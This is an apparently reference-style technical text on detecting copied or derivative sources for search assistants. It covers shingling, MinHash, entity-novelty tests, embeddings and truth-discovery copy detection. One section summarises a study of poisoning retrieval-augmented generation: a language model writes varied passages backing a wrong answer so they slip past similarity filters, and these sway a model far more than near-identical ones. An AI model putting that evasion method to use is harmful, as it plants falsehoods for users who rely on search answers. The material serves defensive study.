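An auditor can trace five pages by hand, but a system that must do this for every question needs software to identify pages that come from the same source. Most such software starts by comparing wording. The standard procedure dates from the 1990s, when Broder, Glassman and colleagues used it in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* to group 30 million documents collected by the search engine AltaVista. It finds near-verbatim copies accurately and with little computation. Finding rewritten text requires other, less reliable methods.

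### Measuring shared wording

The first step is to remove boilerplate, such as menus, login notices and legal disclaimers, which a site repeats on many pages. Otherwise two unrelated articles can look alike because they carry the same disclaimer. Boilerplate can be identified by how often it recurs. Metales and colleagues deleted recurring lines, and Broder and colleagues ignored any word sequence that more than 1,000 documents shared. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, describes another method for news, which keeps only word sequences that begin with a very common word such as "the" or "for". These words are much more common in articles than in menus, so most of the sequences compared come from the article.

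Next, the software cuts the text into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. Metales and colleagues used five words. For single sentences, three words work better:

- Wire story: The new bridge cost the town 48 million euros.
- Edited copy: The new bridge cost taxpayers 48 million euros.

| Only in the wire story | In both | Only in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| bridge cost the | the new bridge | bridge cost taxpayers |
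| cost the town | new bridge cost | cost taxpayers 48 |
| the town 48 | 48 million euros | taxpayers 48 million |
| town 48 million | | |

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together. The copy shares three of ten shingles with the wire story and scores 0.3. The true sentence, "The new bridge cost the town 84 million euros", shares four of ten and scores 0.4. The true sentence scores higher than the copy even though it contradicts the wire story, because the measure depends on shared wording and not on what a sentence asserts.

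One changed word can alter as many shingles as a shingle has words, so an edit lowers the similarity more in a short text than in a long one. A 400-word article has 396 five-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle leaves the similarity at about 0.98, but changing 20 words, spread evenly through the article, brings it just below 0.6. The method can therefore detect a copy after light editing, but not after someone has rephrased every sentence.

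Cutting a story also lowers the score. If the broadcaster in the bridge example keeps a fifth of the wire story word for word, the Jaccard similarity is only 0.2. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* defines a second measure for such cases, containment, which is the share of one text's shingles that also occur in the other. The broadcaster's page would have a containment of 1 in the wire story. Containment also suits agency copy that a newspaper has placed inside its own longer article.

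### Comparing millions of pages

Ten search results form 45 pairs, and a system can compute the similarity of each pair exactly. An archive of 200,000 articles forms about 20 billion pairs, so anyone working at that scale needs shortcuts.

One shortcut, MinHash, replaces an article's shingles with a short list of numbers. The software gives each distinct shingle an effectively random number, which is the same wherever the shingle occurs, and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The wire sentence and its edited copy have ten distinct shingles between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two texts' numbers match if the smallest belongs to one of the three shared shingles, and differ if it belongs to one of the other seven, which each occur in only one text. The chance of a match is therefore 3/10, which equals the Jaccard similarity.

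One match or mismatch is a poor estimate of similarity, so the software repeats the process with many different numberings and uses the share of matches as its estimate. Metales and colleagues used 64 numberings, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 for two articles with a true similarity of 0.6. Broder thought that 100 samples were reasonable for practical use and 200 were more than enough.

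The other shortcut, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids comparing most pairs at all. The software divides each article's list of numbers into bands and sorts articles into buckets according to the contents of each band. Two articles become a candidate pair if they match on every number in at least one band. If their Jaccard similarity is *s*, a band of *r* numbers matches with probability *s^r*, and at least one of *b* bands matches with probability

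1 − (1 − *s^r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of five numbers, this gives:

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The software then compares the full lists for the candidate pairs and drops those below its threshold. This removes false candidates but can't recover pairs that the first stage missed. With the settings in the table, the first stage would miss a fifth of the pairs at exactly 0.6. A designer who wants to link every pair above 0.6 should therefore make that stage looser, with more bands or fewer numbers in each band.

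### Joining pairs into copy groups

The last step joins linked pairs into copy groups, the sets of reports that a system classifies as sharing an origin. The system can put dependent reports in separate groups (a false split), which counts one origin several times, or put independent reports in one group (a false merge), which hides real corroboration.

The usual rule puts two articles in the same group if any path of links connects them. If the software links A to B and B to C, all three go in the same group, even if A and C have little in common. Broder and colleagues compare this to the drafts of a paper, where each version is roughly the same as the one before but version 100 is probably quite different from version 1.

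A single page can also connect two unrelated stories. Suppose a news digest reprints the bridge story and an equally long story about a school fire. Its Jaccard similarity to each is about 0.5, so a threshold slightly below that would put all three pages in one group, although the two stories share no text. A higher threshold makes this less likely. If pages A and C each have a similarity of at least 0.6 to page B, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.2, because one minus the Jaccard similarity obeys the triangle inequality. A longer chain of similar pages can still connect articles that share no text.

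The problem was small in the news archive that Metales and colleagues studied. Of 4,974 groups with three or more articles, 5% contained a pair with a similarity below 0.6, and none contained a pair below 0.3. In these groups, 98% of the articles were near-copies of the earliest one.

False links between articles may be a bigger problem in larger or messier collections. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) ran a hashing method on 10 million scanned articles from old American newspapers. The resulting groups averaged 11.6 articles, compared with 6.3 in a sample that people had grouped by hand. False links had probably joined separate groups, even though the researchers used community detection, a technique that cuts stray links between clusters. Another safeguard is to require every article to match the earliest one in its group, but that article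 isn't necessarily the origin, which may be a press release that the collection doesn't include.

### How well comparing wording works

Metales and colleagues used a detector with a threshold of 0.6, and 82% of the linked pairs they labelled were genuine. After they removed shared lines, 97% of the labelled pairs that were still linked were genuine. Removing those lines eliminated 24 false links but also seven genuine ones.

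The same detector caught 92% of edited reprints but none of the rewrites by phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers made the edited reprints by removing the agency credit, the place line and the first line of text, then cutting the last 30%, to imitate a newspaper's edits. The rewrites had a median similarity to the originals of 0.04 to 0.06, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have helped.

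Real editors can make messier changes than these simulated ones. Silcock and colleagues built a test set of real reprints by having people group front-page articles from 973 newspapers by hand. The average Jaccard similarity between two reprints of one story was only 0.23 with five-word shingles, and 19% of the pairs shared no ten-word sequence. Errors in scanning the old pages, which web pages don't have, caused some of this, but local editors had also shortened the stories, as they still do. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the human grouping and 0 means chance, hashing scored 73.7.

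### Checking for new names and figures

A rewrite changes the words but usually keeps the names, dates and figures. A reporter who covers the same event separately tends to find another witness or another number. The entity-novelty test that Metales and colleagues propose uses this difference. Software extracts the named entities (people, organisations, places, dates, amounts and so on) and the quotations from an earlier report *o* and a later report *r*. If E(*r*) and E(*o*) are the two sets of items, the novelty of the later report is

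N(*r* | *o*) = number of items in E(*r*) but not in E(*o*) / number of items in E(*r*)

This is one minus the containment of the later report's items in the earlier report, so shortening a story doesn't hide it as long as the remaining items are old. The test treats the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. In the bridge example, the results might be:

| Later report | Items also in the wire story | New items | Novelty |
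|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine's rewrite | Town, river, mayor, builder, 48 million euros, 310 metres, Saturday | 2019 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| Weekly paper's own report | Town, river, mayor, builder | 84 million euros, town clerk, bank, steel supplier, date of the contract, quotation from the clerk | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The test correctly flags the magazine and passes the weekly paper. But if a language model had added four invented names to the magazine's version, that version would have scored 5/12, or 0.42, for novelty and passed as independent.

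Metales and colleagues measured the test on model rewrites and on pairs of real articles that they had labelled without seeing the scores:

| Later report | Number | Median novelty | Flagged as copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 200 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 200 | 0.31 | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 63 | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 100 | 0.68 | 1% |

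The AUC, a common summary of such results, is here the probability that a randomly chosen rewrite has lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The test's AUC was 0.98 for rewrites by phi4 and by Llama 3.2, and 0.99 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the rewrites included invented details, the AUC fell only to 0.95, but the share of rewrites the test missed at the fixed threshold rose from 9% to 26%.

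These rewrites favored the test because the researchers had told the models to keep every name and number. Journalists working from a wire story or a press release usually add names and figures of their own, which is why the test recognised only 11 of 63 such articles. This was a hard sample, since all 63 shared too little wording with their partners for the ordinary detector to catch, but a second detector would be most useful for articles like these.

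The test also scores whole articles, but independence has to be judged claim by claim. If the engineering magazine interviewed its own steel expert and named six other bridges, its article would probably pass the test even though its cost figure still came from the agency.

The opposite error is likely with short reports. If the weekly paper had published two lines confirming the agency's figure from the contract, they might contain only the town's name and the cost, and the test would give them a novelty of 0. The test is therefore a poor fit for search snippets. It also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", because the names are the same. It matches items almost literally, so "€48m" would count as new unless the software first converted amounts to a standard form.

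The single false alarm among 100 independent reports is encouraging, but the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The researchers also left out the 25 of the original 250 pairs that the two labellers disagreed about. Such borderline cases are probably harder for software too.

### Why similar meaning isn't evidence of copying

One way to find rewrites is to compare meanings, since a rewrite keeps the meaning of the original. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. TF-IDF is an older and simpler method. It gives a word more weight the more often an article uses it and the fewer other articles contain it, then compares articles by their weighted words. Names and unusual figures get high weights, so TF-IDF partly does the same job as the entity-novelty test.

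Metales and colleagues compared the methods on model rewrites and on articles that journalists had derived from a shared source:

| Method | AUC, model rewrites | Model rewrites caught with 5% false alarms | AUC, journalists' articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word shingles | 0.92 | 6% | 0.90 |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 64% | 0.80 |
| MiniLM, a small embedding model | 0.87 | 50% | 0.61–0.76 |
| GTE-large, a larger one | 0.94 | 75% | 0.61–0.76 |
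| Gemini embedding | 0.97 | 61% | 0.61–0.76 |
| Entity novelty | 0.98 | 91% | 0.61–0.63 |

The last column gives ranges for groups of methods. The false-alarm column uses a rougher set of comparison articles, and about half of those in a hand-checked sample were about a different event. On the carefully labelled set, TF-IDF and the Gemini embedding separated rewrites from independent reports about as well as entity novelty did. A simple list of shared entities did slightly better than all three, with an AUC of 0.99, so the quotations contributed nothing.

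No method was best at both tasks. Shingles worked best on the journalists' articles because some of them kept long passages from the source, but a detector would need a threshold far below 0.6 to use that signal. Checking both shingles and entities covers more kinds of copying than checking either alone.

Embeddings have a more basic difficulty, which is that two reporters who separately describe the same bridge opening produce texts with nearly the same meaning. An embedding model that rates those texts as similar is doing what it was trained to do. The tested models gave median similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports of one event and 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites. The more exactly an independent report confirms a story, the more it looks like a copy by this measure. A system that deletes passages with very similar meanings may therefore delete its best corroboration. *Cross-Attention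 Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) describes the same difficulty as its central problem, which is how to remove true duplicates without discarding passages that only share a topic.

Training a model to recognise reprints helps. In the test by Silcock and colleagues, an embedding model trained to detect similar meaning scored 70, below hashing. After they trained it on pairs of newspaper articles, including similar-looking pairs with different origins, it scored 91.5. Most of its remaining false links joined different articles about the same story, articles with the same quotation, or an article and its later update. However, the model was trained to recognise reprints, and the test contained no rewrites by language models.

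Bara built a harder case, in which reports on one memo used different vocabulary and reports on separate memos used the same vocabulary. No matter how he set the similarity threshold, either the false-merge rate or the false-split rate was at least 85%. Few real collections would be that misleading, but someone trying to deceive a detector can create one.

### Passages written to pass a filter

For *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) had a language model write six passages for each of nearly 3,000 questions. Each set of six supported the same wrong answer in different words. For 500 of the questions, Lee and Kim compared these sets with six passages that were nearly identical to one another.

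A filter that measured the overlap in individual words between passages, with a threshold of 0.60, flagged every group of nearly identical passages and none of the varied groups. The mis​sed groups were partly a result of the test's design, because an earlier selection step had removed passages whose overlap exceeded the threshold. But it was easy to produce passages that did not exceed it, and an attacker could do the same.

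A filter based on E5, an embedding model, could catch the varied groups, but only by also flagging honest passages:

| Similarity threshold | Varied groups flagged | Honest pairs on one topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 1.8% false-alarm rate applies to each pair of pages, so the expected number of false links grows with the number of pairs. Ten independently written pages on one topic form 45 pairs, which would give about 0.8 false links on average. At the 0.90 threshold there would be about five, and joining linked pairs could then merge most of the pages into one group.

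The varied passages were also more effective at planting their answer. Lee and Kim showed the model Qwen2.5-72B six planted passages along with two that supported the right answer and two others. The model gave the planted answer to 4.0% of the questions when the six were nearly identical and to 22.8% when they were varied. It gave the right answer about equally rarely in both cases, at 16% and 19%. With nearly identical passages, it mostly declined to answer or gave a third answer, so those passages also did a lot of damage but were less useful to the attacker.

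### Choosing a threshold

For word-for-word copying, the exact threshold makes little difference. In the archive that Metales and colleagues studied, moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the share of linked articles only from 19.9% to 17.4%. For rewrites it matters much more. Raising the threshold of the entity-novelty test catches more copies and merges more independent reports:

| Novelty threshold | Plain rewrites caught | Rewrites with invented details caught | Journalists' articles from one source caught | Independent reports wrongly flagged |
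|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 47% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 91% | 74% | 17% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 86% | 30% | 5% |

Raising the threshold is worthwhile if the false splits it prevents would do more harm than the false merges it adds. Suppose a designer considers moving from 0.4 to 0.5 and expects as many journalists' articles from a shared source as independent reports. Among 100 of each, the change prevents 13 false splits and adds four false merges, so it is worthwhile unless a false merge does more than about three times as much harm as a false split. If independent reports are nine times as common, the change adds 36 false merges for every 13 false splits it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a false split does at least 2.8 times as much harm as a false merge. These numbers are rough because the false-alarm rates come from only one error at 0.4 and five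 at 0.5 among 100 pairs.

For most search assistants, treating copies as independent sources (a false split) is probably a worse error than treating independent sources as copies (a false merge). A false split can make a wrong answer look confirmed and end the search, whereas a false merge usually leads to another search or a more cautious answer. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, raising the false-merge rate from 5% to 30% lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted from 49% to 42%. The loss was modest partly because half of the true claims had only one source, so there was nothing to merge. False merges matter more in a system that issues a warning once two independent sources report a disease outbreak, because they could delay a real alarm.

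A designer who expects deliberate rewriting has more reason to accept false merges, because a single missed copy looks like a second source. If the test detects each of ten rewrites with a probability of 91% and its misses are independent, it has a 61% chance of missing at least one. In practice, the misses tended to cluster. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the test missed at least one rewrite for three of the articles, or for ten of them if phi4 added invented details. In this experiment, a rewrite could also join a group by resembling another rewrite already in it, which recovered some copies that a direct comparison with the original would have missed.

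Similarity thresholds don't transfer well between methods or collections. A score of 0.9 may mean something different in one embedding model than in another, so a designer has to label a sample of pairs from the system's own search results and count the false matches and the missed ones. When Silcock and colleagues applied the hashing settings they had tuned on old newspapers to modern web news, the method linked 40 times as many pairs as their trained model, and many of those links were false.

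## Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Shared mistakes in the values can reveal copying between two websites that list only flight times or share prices, even though there is hardly any text to compare. Similarly, a teacher learns little from two exam papers with the same right answers, but if both also contain the same odd wrong answers, one pupil probably copied from the other.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a calculation. Its method belongs to truth discovery, which takes conflicting values from many sources and estimates which values are true and how accurate each source is. The two estimates depend on each other, because a source is accurate if most of its values are true, and a value is more likely to be true if accurate sources give it. Copying distorts both estimates. When five sites copy a false value, its popularity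 can make it look true, and the sites then look accurate for giving it.

### What a shared mistake is worth

Suppose two websites list facts about many bridges. A site that gathers a fact itself gets the true value with probability A = 0.8 and otherwise gives one of n = 10 false values at random. A copier takes a share c = 0.8 of its values from the other site and gathers the rest itself. For any fact that both sites list, there are three possible outcomes:

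| Outcome | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | A² = 0.64 | cA + (1 − c)A² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | (1 − A)²/n = 0.004 | c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)²/n = 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | (1 − c) × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

Two independent sites are both wrong on 4% of facts and give the same false value in a tenth of those cases, so they share a mistake on 0.4% of facts. A copier repeats the original's mistake whenever it copies that fact, which makes shared mistakes about 40 times as common between a copier and its original as between independent sites. Shared true values are only 1.2 times as common, because accurate sites already agree on most of them. Disagreement is evidence against copying, since it is five times as likely between independent sites.

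The ratios for separate facts multiply. One shared falsehood is slightly stronger evidence of copying than 20 shared truths, and one disagreement cancels the evidence from about nine shared truths.

A shared false value is stronger evidence of copying when there are more ways to be wrong. If there are 100 possible false values, two sites are about 400 times as likely to share one when one site copies the other as when they are independent. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio is only about 4. The ratio also falls when independent sites tend to make the same mistakes. If two such sites agree half the time when both are wrong, it is about 8. Dong and colleagues extended the model to treat common false values as weaker evidence.

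### Estimating truth, accuracy and copying together

The calculation requires knowing which shared values are false, which is also what the algorithm is trying to find out. The algorithm therefore estimates the probability of copying for each pair of sources, uses those probabilities to discount votes, picks the value with the most votes for each fact, and then uses the chosen values to estimate copying again.

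The five-database example from the beginning of this reference shows how this works. Databases 4 and 5 copy database 3, and italics mark false values. MSR stands for Microsoft Research.

| Researcher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | *Berkeley* | MIT | MIT | *Microsoft* |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | *Wisconsin* | *Wisconsin* | *Wisconsin* |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
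| Carey | UC Irvine | *AT&T* | *BEA* | *BEA* | *BEA* |
| Halevy | Google | Google | *Washington* | *Washington* | *Washington* |

Someone who already knew the truth could easily detect the copying. Databases 1 and 2 share three truths and disagree twice, which the ratios above convert to odds of about 14 to 1 against copying. Databases 3 and 4 share two truths and three falsehoods, which gives odds of about 94,000 to 1 in favor of copying.

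The algorithm starts without information about which values are true, so it allows for each shared value being true or false. In the first round it gives databases 1 and 2 a dependence probability of 0.87, because they agree on three of five researchers. Each pair among databases 3, 4 and 5 gets 0.99.

The algorithm then counts the votes for each value, taking the sources one at a time. The first source gets a full vote, and each later source gets a fraction of a vote equal to the estimated probability that it didn't copy the value from any source already counted. To find this fraction, the algorithm calculates 1 − cP for each earlier source, where P is the probability that the two sources are dependent, and multiplies the results. The three votes for Washington shrink to about 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24. The two for Google shrink to 1.3, so Google narrowly wins.

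Once Google and MSR have won, databases 1 and 2 appear to share only true values, and their dependence probability drops to 0.18. Google's total rises to 1.85 votes while Washington's stays at about 1.25. The algorithm settles on the right employer for four of the five researchers but still gets Carey wrong, because BEA has 1.25 votes and the other two answers have one each.

Accounting for accuracy solves that case. The algorithm gives each source's vote a weight that grows with the source's estimated accuracy, then multiplies that weight by the discount for copying. Database 1 gradually gains weight because its values keep winning, and in the fourth round UC Irvine overtakes BEA. The final accuracy estimates for the five databases are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, compared with real figures of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

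If the algorithm began with an ordinary vote, the three related databases would win and their shared mistakes would look true, so most of the evidence of copying would disappear. If it weighted sources by accuracy without checking for copying, it would rate databases 3 and 4 as the most accurate of the five, which would make their errors harder to overturn.

The discount is an approximation. When three sources agree and each pair has a dependence probability of 0.4, it gives them 2.14 votes, while an exact calculation over every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08. Dong and colleagues proved that the approximation never understates the exact count and never exceeds it by more than half. The algorithm also isn't guaranteed to settle on an answer once it takes the sources' accuracy into account. It stops if it starts switching back and forth between two answers.

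### Working out who copied whom

Discounting votes mainly requires knowing that two sources are dependent. Finding where a value came from also requires knowing which source copied the other, and shared mistakes alone can't show that.

Differences in accuracy can help show which site copied. Suppose site X is right 90% of the time and site Y 60%. Most of the values they share should be true if Y copied from X, but many should be false if X copied from Y. With the same ten false values and copying rate as before, each shared truth favors Y as the copier by 1.4 to 1, and each shared falsehood favors X by 4 to 1. Disagreements don't help identify the copier. If the sites share nine truths and one falsehood, Y is the likelier copier by about 5.5 to 1.

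This clue fails when the two sources are equally accurate. In the five-database example, the algorithm gives each direction of copying between databases 3 and 4 a probability of 0.49, because an exact copy has the same accuracy as its original.

*Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2010) added other clues, such as formatting. If one bookstore always writes "Lazar, Jonathan", another always writes "Jonathan Lazar", and a third uses both, the third probably copied from the other two. The paper also considers which items two sources share, because copiers often take whole records. For example, two catalogues might list the same five books, with four facts for each, and agree on 12 of the 20 facts. When the model treats each fact separately, the evidence is 14 to 1 against copying. When it considers whole records, the evidence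 is 188 to 1 in favor of copying if the 12 facts make up three complete records, but only 1.4 to 1 if they are scattered over all five books.

These changes made the model much better at identifying which source had copied from the other. When the researchers simulated chains of copiers using bookstore data, the 2009 method detected every direct copying relationship but got the direction right for only 18% of them. The new model found 76% of them with the right direction.

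Even with good evidence for each pair, a system can misread the larger pattern. If B and C both copied from A, they share A's mistakes and look as if one copied the other. A chain in which C copied B and B copied A makes C look like a copier of A. Counting shared values can't distinguish these cases. In the following example, A always lists values 1 to 100, of which the last 20 are common elsewhere. A shares 50 values with B and 50 with C, and B and C share 30, in every row:

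| Values B lists | Values C lists | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 and 101–130 | 51–130 | C copied from both A and B |
| 1–50 | 21–70 | B and C each copied from A |
| 1–50 | 21–50 and 81–100 | C copied from B, which copied from A |

In the first row, A doesn't have the 30 values that B and C share, so B and C can't both have copied them from A. In the second row, A has every value that B and C share, plus 20 that C has and B lacks. In the third row, the only values C shares with A but not with B are common ones, which C could have got independently.

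The algorithm applies the same reasoning to larger collections. For each source, it first accepts the copying relationship that best explains the others, then drops any relationships no longer needed to explain the shared values. Among 877 online bookstores, this cut the number of suspected copying pairs from 1,553 to 465.

In a test on 18 weather websites, the researchers identified 14 pairs with probable copying. Checking pairs separately found 12 of them, along with 26 false ones, while the global method found 11 and only three false ones. But for nine of the 14 pairs, the researchers had inferred direct copying partly from how much data the sites shared, so the test isn't fully independent of the method.

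The method also assumes that the collection contains every relevant source, but two companies that supplied several of the weather sites were missing. When an origin is missing, two sites that copied from it may look as if one copied the other. This mistake has little effect on vote counting, since the two sites are dependent either way, but it would mislead someone looking for the origin.

Computing time is also a constraint, because 877 bookstores form about 385,000 pairs. The full global analysis took more than four hours. Approximations cut this to 27 minutes, partly by examining only the 6% of books that gave strong evidence of copying.

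### Tests on bookstores, stocks and flights

Dong and colleagues' 2009 paper tested the method on the same bookstores, which often listed different authors for the same book. The researchers checked the covers of 100 books for the correct authors. A majority vote gave the right author list for 71 books, and weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79. Discounting copies alone gave 83, and doing both gave 87. Being copied often was no sign of quality, as a vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58% of the books.

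They also simulated deliberate attacks on a collection of 25 honest sources, only five of them independent. Even 1,000 false sources couldn't overturn one true value if they copied everything else from a single member of their group. But six were enough if they copied only half of their other values and filled in the rest at random. Four were enough if the source they copied was accurate about everything except the planted value and they copied 80% of its values. Changing five values in that way took more than 700 sources. An attacker who publishes mostly accurate information can therefore plant an occasional falsehood with only a few sources.

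Li, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, studied 2011 data from 55 websites on stocks and 38 on flights. To find groups of sites that shared data, they mostly checked the sites for declared partnerships, embedded search forms and redirected queries, so the counts below probably miss some copying. They took the correct values for flights from airline websites and those for stocks from a vote among five major financial sites.

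| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in groups that shared data | 13 of 55 | 16 of 38 |
| Values correct by majority vote | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Same, with one site kept from each group | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Algorithm that detects copying itself | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| Same algorithm, given each site's accuracy and the known groups | 95.8% | 96.0% |

Removing known copies helped more with flights because several groups of flight sites shared poor data. One group of four sites was right only 53% of the time. The copy-detecting algorithm corrected more than half of the majority vote's errors on flights. Several methods that estimated each site's accuracy but ignored copying did worse than the vote, because sites that repeated one another's errors appeared accurate.

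On stock data, the same algorithm did worse than a vote. It treated numbers that were slightly off as false, so two sites with nearly correct figures seemed to share a mistake, and it flagged possible copying between many sites that may have been independent. This would be a common problem with news, where one article might give a figure of 84 million euros and two others round it to 80 million. A system needs a rule for which values count as the same before it can recognise a shared mistake.

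The last row of the table suggests that much of the difficulty lies in using conflicting data to estimate how accurate sources are and whether they copy. With good information about both, the same algorithm was the best of those tested on each subject.

### Dependence without copying

Sources can make the same mistakes without copying. Two programs that extract facts from web pages may misread the same sentence because they use similar rules. Other sources agree on truths because they cover the same subject, but make different mistakes. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) handles all these cases by measuring how often a group of sources states the same true claims and how often it states the same false ones.

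Suppose each of three sources states 60% of the true claims on some subject and 20% of the false ones. The value of a claim that all three state depends on how their claims overlap:

| Relation among the sources | All three state a true claim | All three state a false claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.216 | 0.008 | 27 |
| Exact copies | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Same truths, separate mistakes | 0.6 | 0.008 | 75 |
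| Separate truths, same mistakes | 0.216 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

In the third row, agreement is stronger evidence than it would be among fully independent sources, so a rule that discounts any group with a lot in common would badly underestimate it. In the fourth row, three agreeing sources provide almost no evidence, even though none of them copied.

The method also handles sources that complement each other. If one program reads only the fact box on a Wikipedia page and another reads only the text, a fact is no less credible when only one of them reports it.

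In one example, five programs extract claims from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Four report the same nonsensical claim, that Obama was "administered by" John G. Roberts, the judge who administered his oath of office. Treating the programs as independent gives the claim a 62% probability of being true. Allowing for their shared mistakes lowers it to 37%.

These overlaps are difficult to measure because doing so requires claims whose truth is already known. Every possible group of sources also needs its own pair of measurements, or about two million measurements for 20 sources. Pochampally and colleagues therefore developed approximations that consider only some of the groups. On three data sets, allowing for correlation improved a combined measure of precision and completeness by 5.2% on average. This figure may be somewhat high because they appear to have measured the overlaps on the same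 labelled claims they used to score the results.

### Why web articles are harder than databases

The stock websites each gave data on at least 900 companies, so their mistakes could form a recognizable pattern. But a search assistant may see only one article from a site, with perhaps eight facts to compare. If two articles agree on all eight and all are true, the combined ratio with the earlier settings is only 4.3 to 1 in favor of copying. Even databases can have little overlap, as with the bookstores, where fewer than 1% of pairs had ten or more books in common.

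A system could record what each site publishes and use claims whose truth has been settled to learn which sites repeat one another's mistakes. This would help identify a newspaper that regularly prints one agency's stories. But it would only show which sites tend to copy, and the system would still have to judge whether a site had copied a particular claim.

A system also has to extract comparable values, which was hard even with tables. The stock websites used 333 different labels, which Li and colleagues matched by hand to 153 kinds of information. Differences in meaning still caused about a third of the disagreements between flight sites in the sample they checked. For example, most sites gave the time a plane left the gate as its departure time, but some gave the time it took off. Two sites that used takeoff times would seem to share hundreds of mistakes, even if neither had copied. Articles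 add other ambiguities, such as whether the cost of a bridge includes its approach roads. If the same language model extracts the values from every article, its extraction errors can also look like mistakes that the articles share.

### When the copiers are the majority

The most basic problem is that the method identifies mistakes using its own estimate of the truth. Suppose five pages give the cost of a bridge as 48 million euros, and only the town's weekly paper gives the correct figure of 84 million. If the algorithm accepts 48 million, the five pages appear to agree on a correct value, which favors copying by only 1.2 to 1 for each pair. If it had the correct figure, the same agreement would favor copying by at least 40 to 1. Accepting the wrong figure therefore hides the evidence of copying that would have exposed the error, and also makes the weekly paper look unreliable.

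Considering copying from the first round gives the algorithm some protection if the sources share enough other values to raise suspicion, but this isn't always enough. Li and colleagues examined 20 of the errors that remained on the flight data, and in seven, more than half of the sites gave the false value.

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested this problem on 13 AI agents built on five language models. Several agents were therefore variants of the same model and tended to make the same mistakes. The study compared three ways of deciding which agents should share a vote. The first grouped agents by the model they ran on, a form of provenance. The second grouped agents that often gave the same answer, whether right or wrong. The third grouped agents that shared errors, judged against the current estimate of the truth.

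In one experiment, Berti-Equille added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to school science questions. Ordinary majority voting collapsed once they formed the majority. The discounting methods gave these results:

| Basis for discounting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Underlying model | about 86% |
| Raw agreement, with the underlying model hidden | about 72% |
| Shared errors | about 46% |

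The first two methods don't use the estimated truth, so a wrong majority can't escape detection in the same way. But discounting by raw agreement also penalizes accurate independent agents, because they agree too. In a simulation with 13 independent agents, this lowered accuracy slightly, from 99.2% to 98.3%.

The original agents showed a similar problem even without any artificial agents. On 160 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, six agents based on Llama 3.2 were right only 43% to 49% of the time, but they formed the largest group. Majority voting was right on 62.4% of questions, and discounting votes by underlying model raised this to 71.6%. Two versions of the 2009 copy-detection method scored 57.0% and 53.0%, below the majority vote, though the differences weren't statistically significant. A standard truth-discovery method ranked the weak Llama agents most reliable.

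But even correct grouping can lower accuracy. Berti-Equille repeated the comparison with many smaller sets of agents. On MMLU, when the largest group was less accurate than the others, discounting by underlying model beat majority voting in 98% of the randomly chosen sets. When the largest group was the most accurate, discounting lost in 84%. In another test, adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised the accuracy of majority voting from 61% to 81%, while the discounted vote stayed at about 71%. The copies added no knowledge but let the best agent outvote weaker ones. A method that used the agents' known accuracy could have given the best agent more weight without any copies.

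Berti-Equille tried two statistics that might show, without any known answers, whether the largest group was helping or hurting, but neither worked reliably. A small number of known answers was far more useful. With 20 labelled questions, choosing the single best agent was more accurate than any of the tested methods for combining agents on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, nearly every agent was right anyway.

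## Tracing a claim to its origin when the text does not show it

Comparing texts or values reveals copying only if the copying left a trace. Suppose two websites each publish the sentence "The new bridge will charge a toll." Two reporters may have asked the town separately, or one site may have copied the other. Both histories can produce the same two pages, but the agreement is stronger evidence of a toll if the reporters worked separately.

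### Why the reports alone can't settle it

Bara proves that no rule can solve this problem in general if it sees only the reports. In the proof, a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, each report is right with a probability *p* that the reader knows, and two reports both answer yes. If one is a copy of the other, the probability that yes is right stays at *p*. If they are independent, it rises to

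*p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

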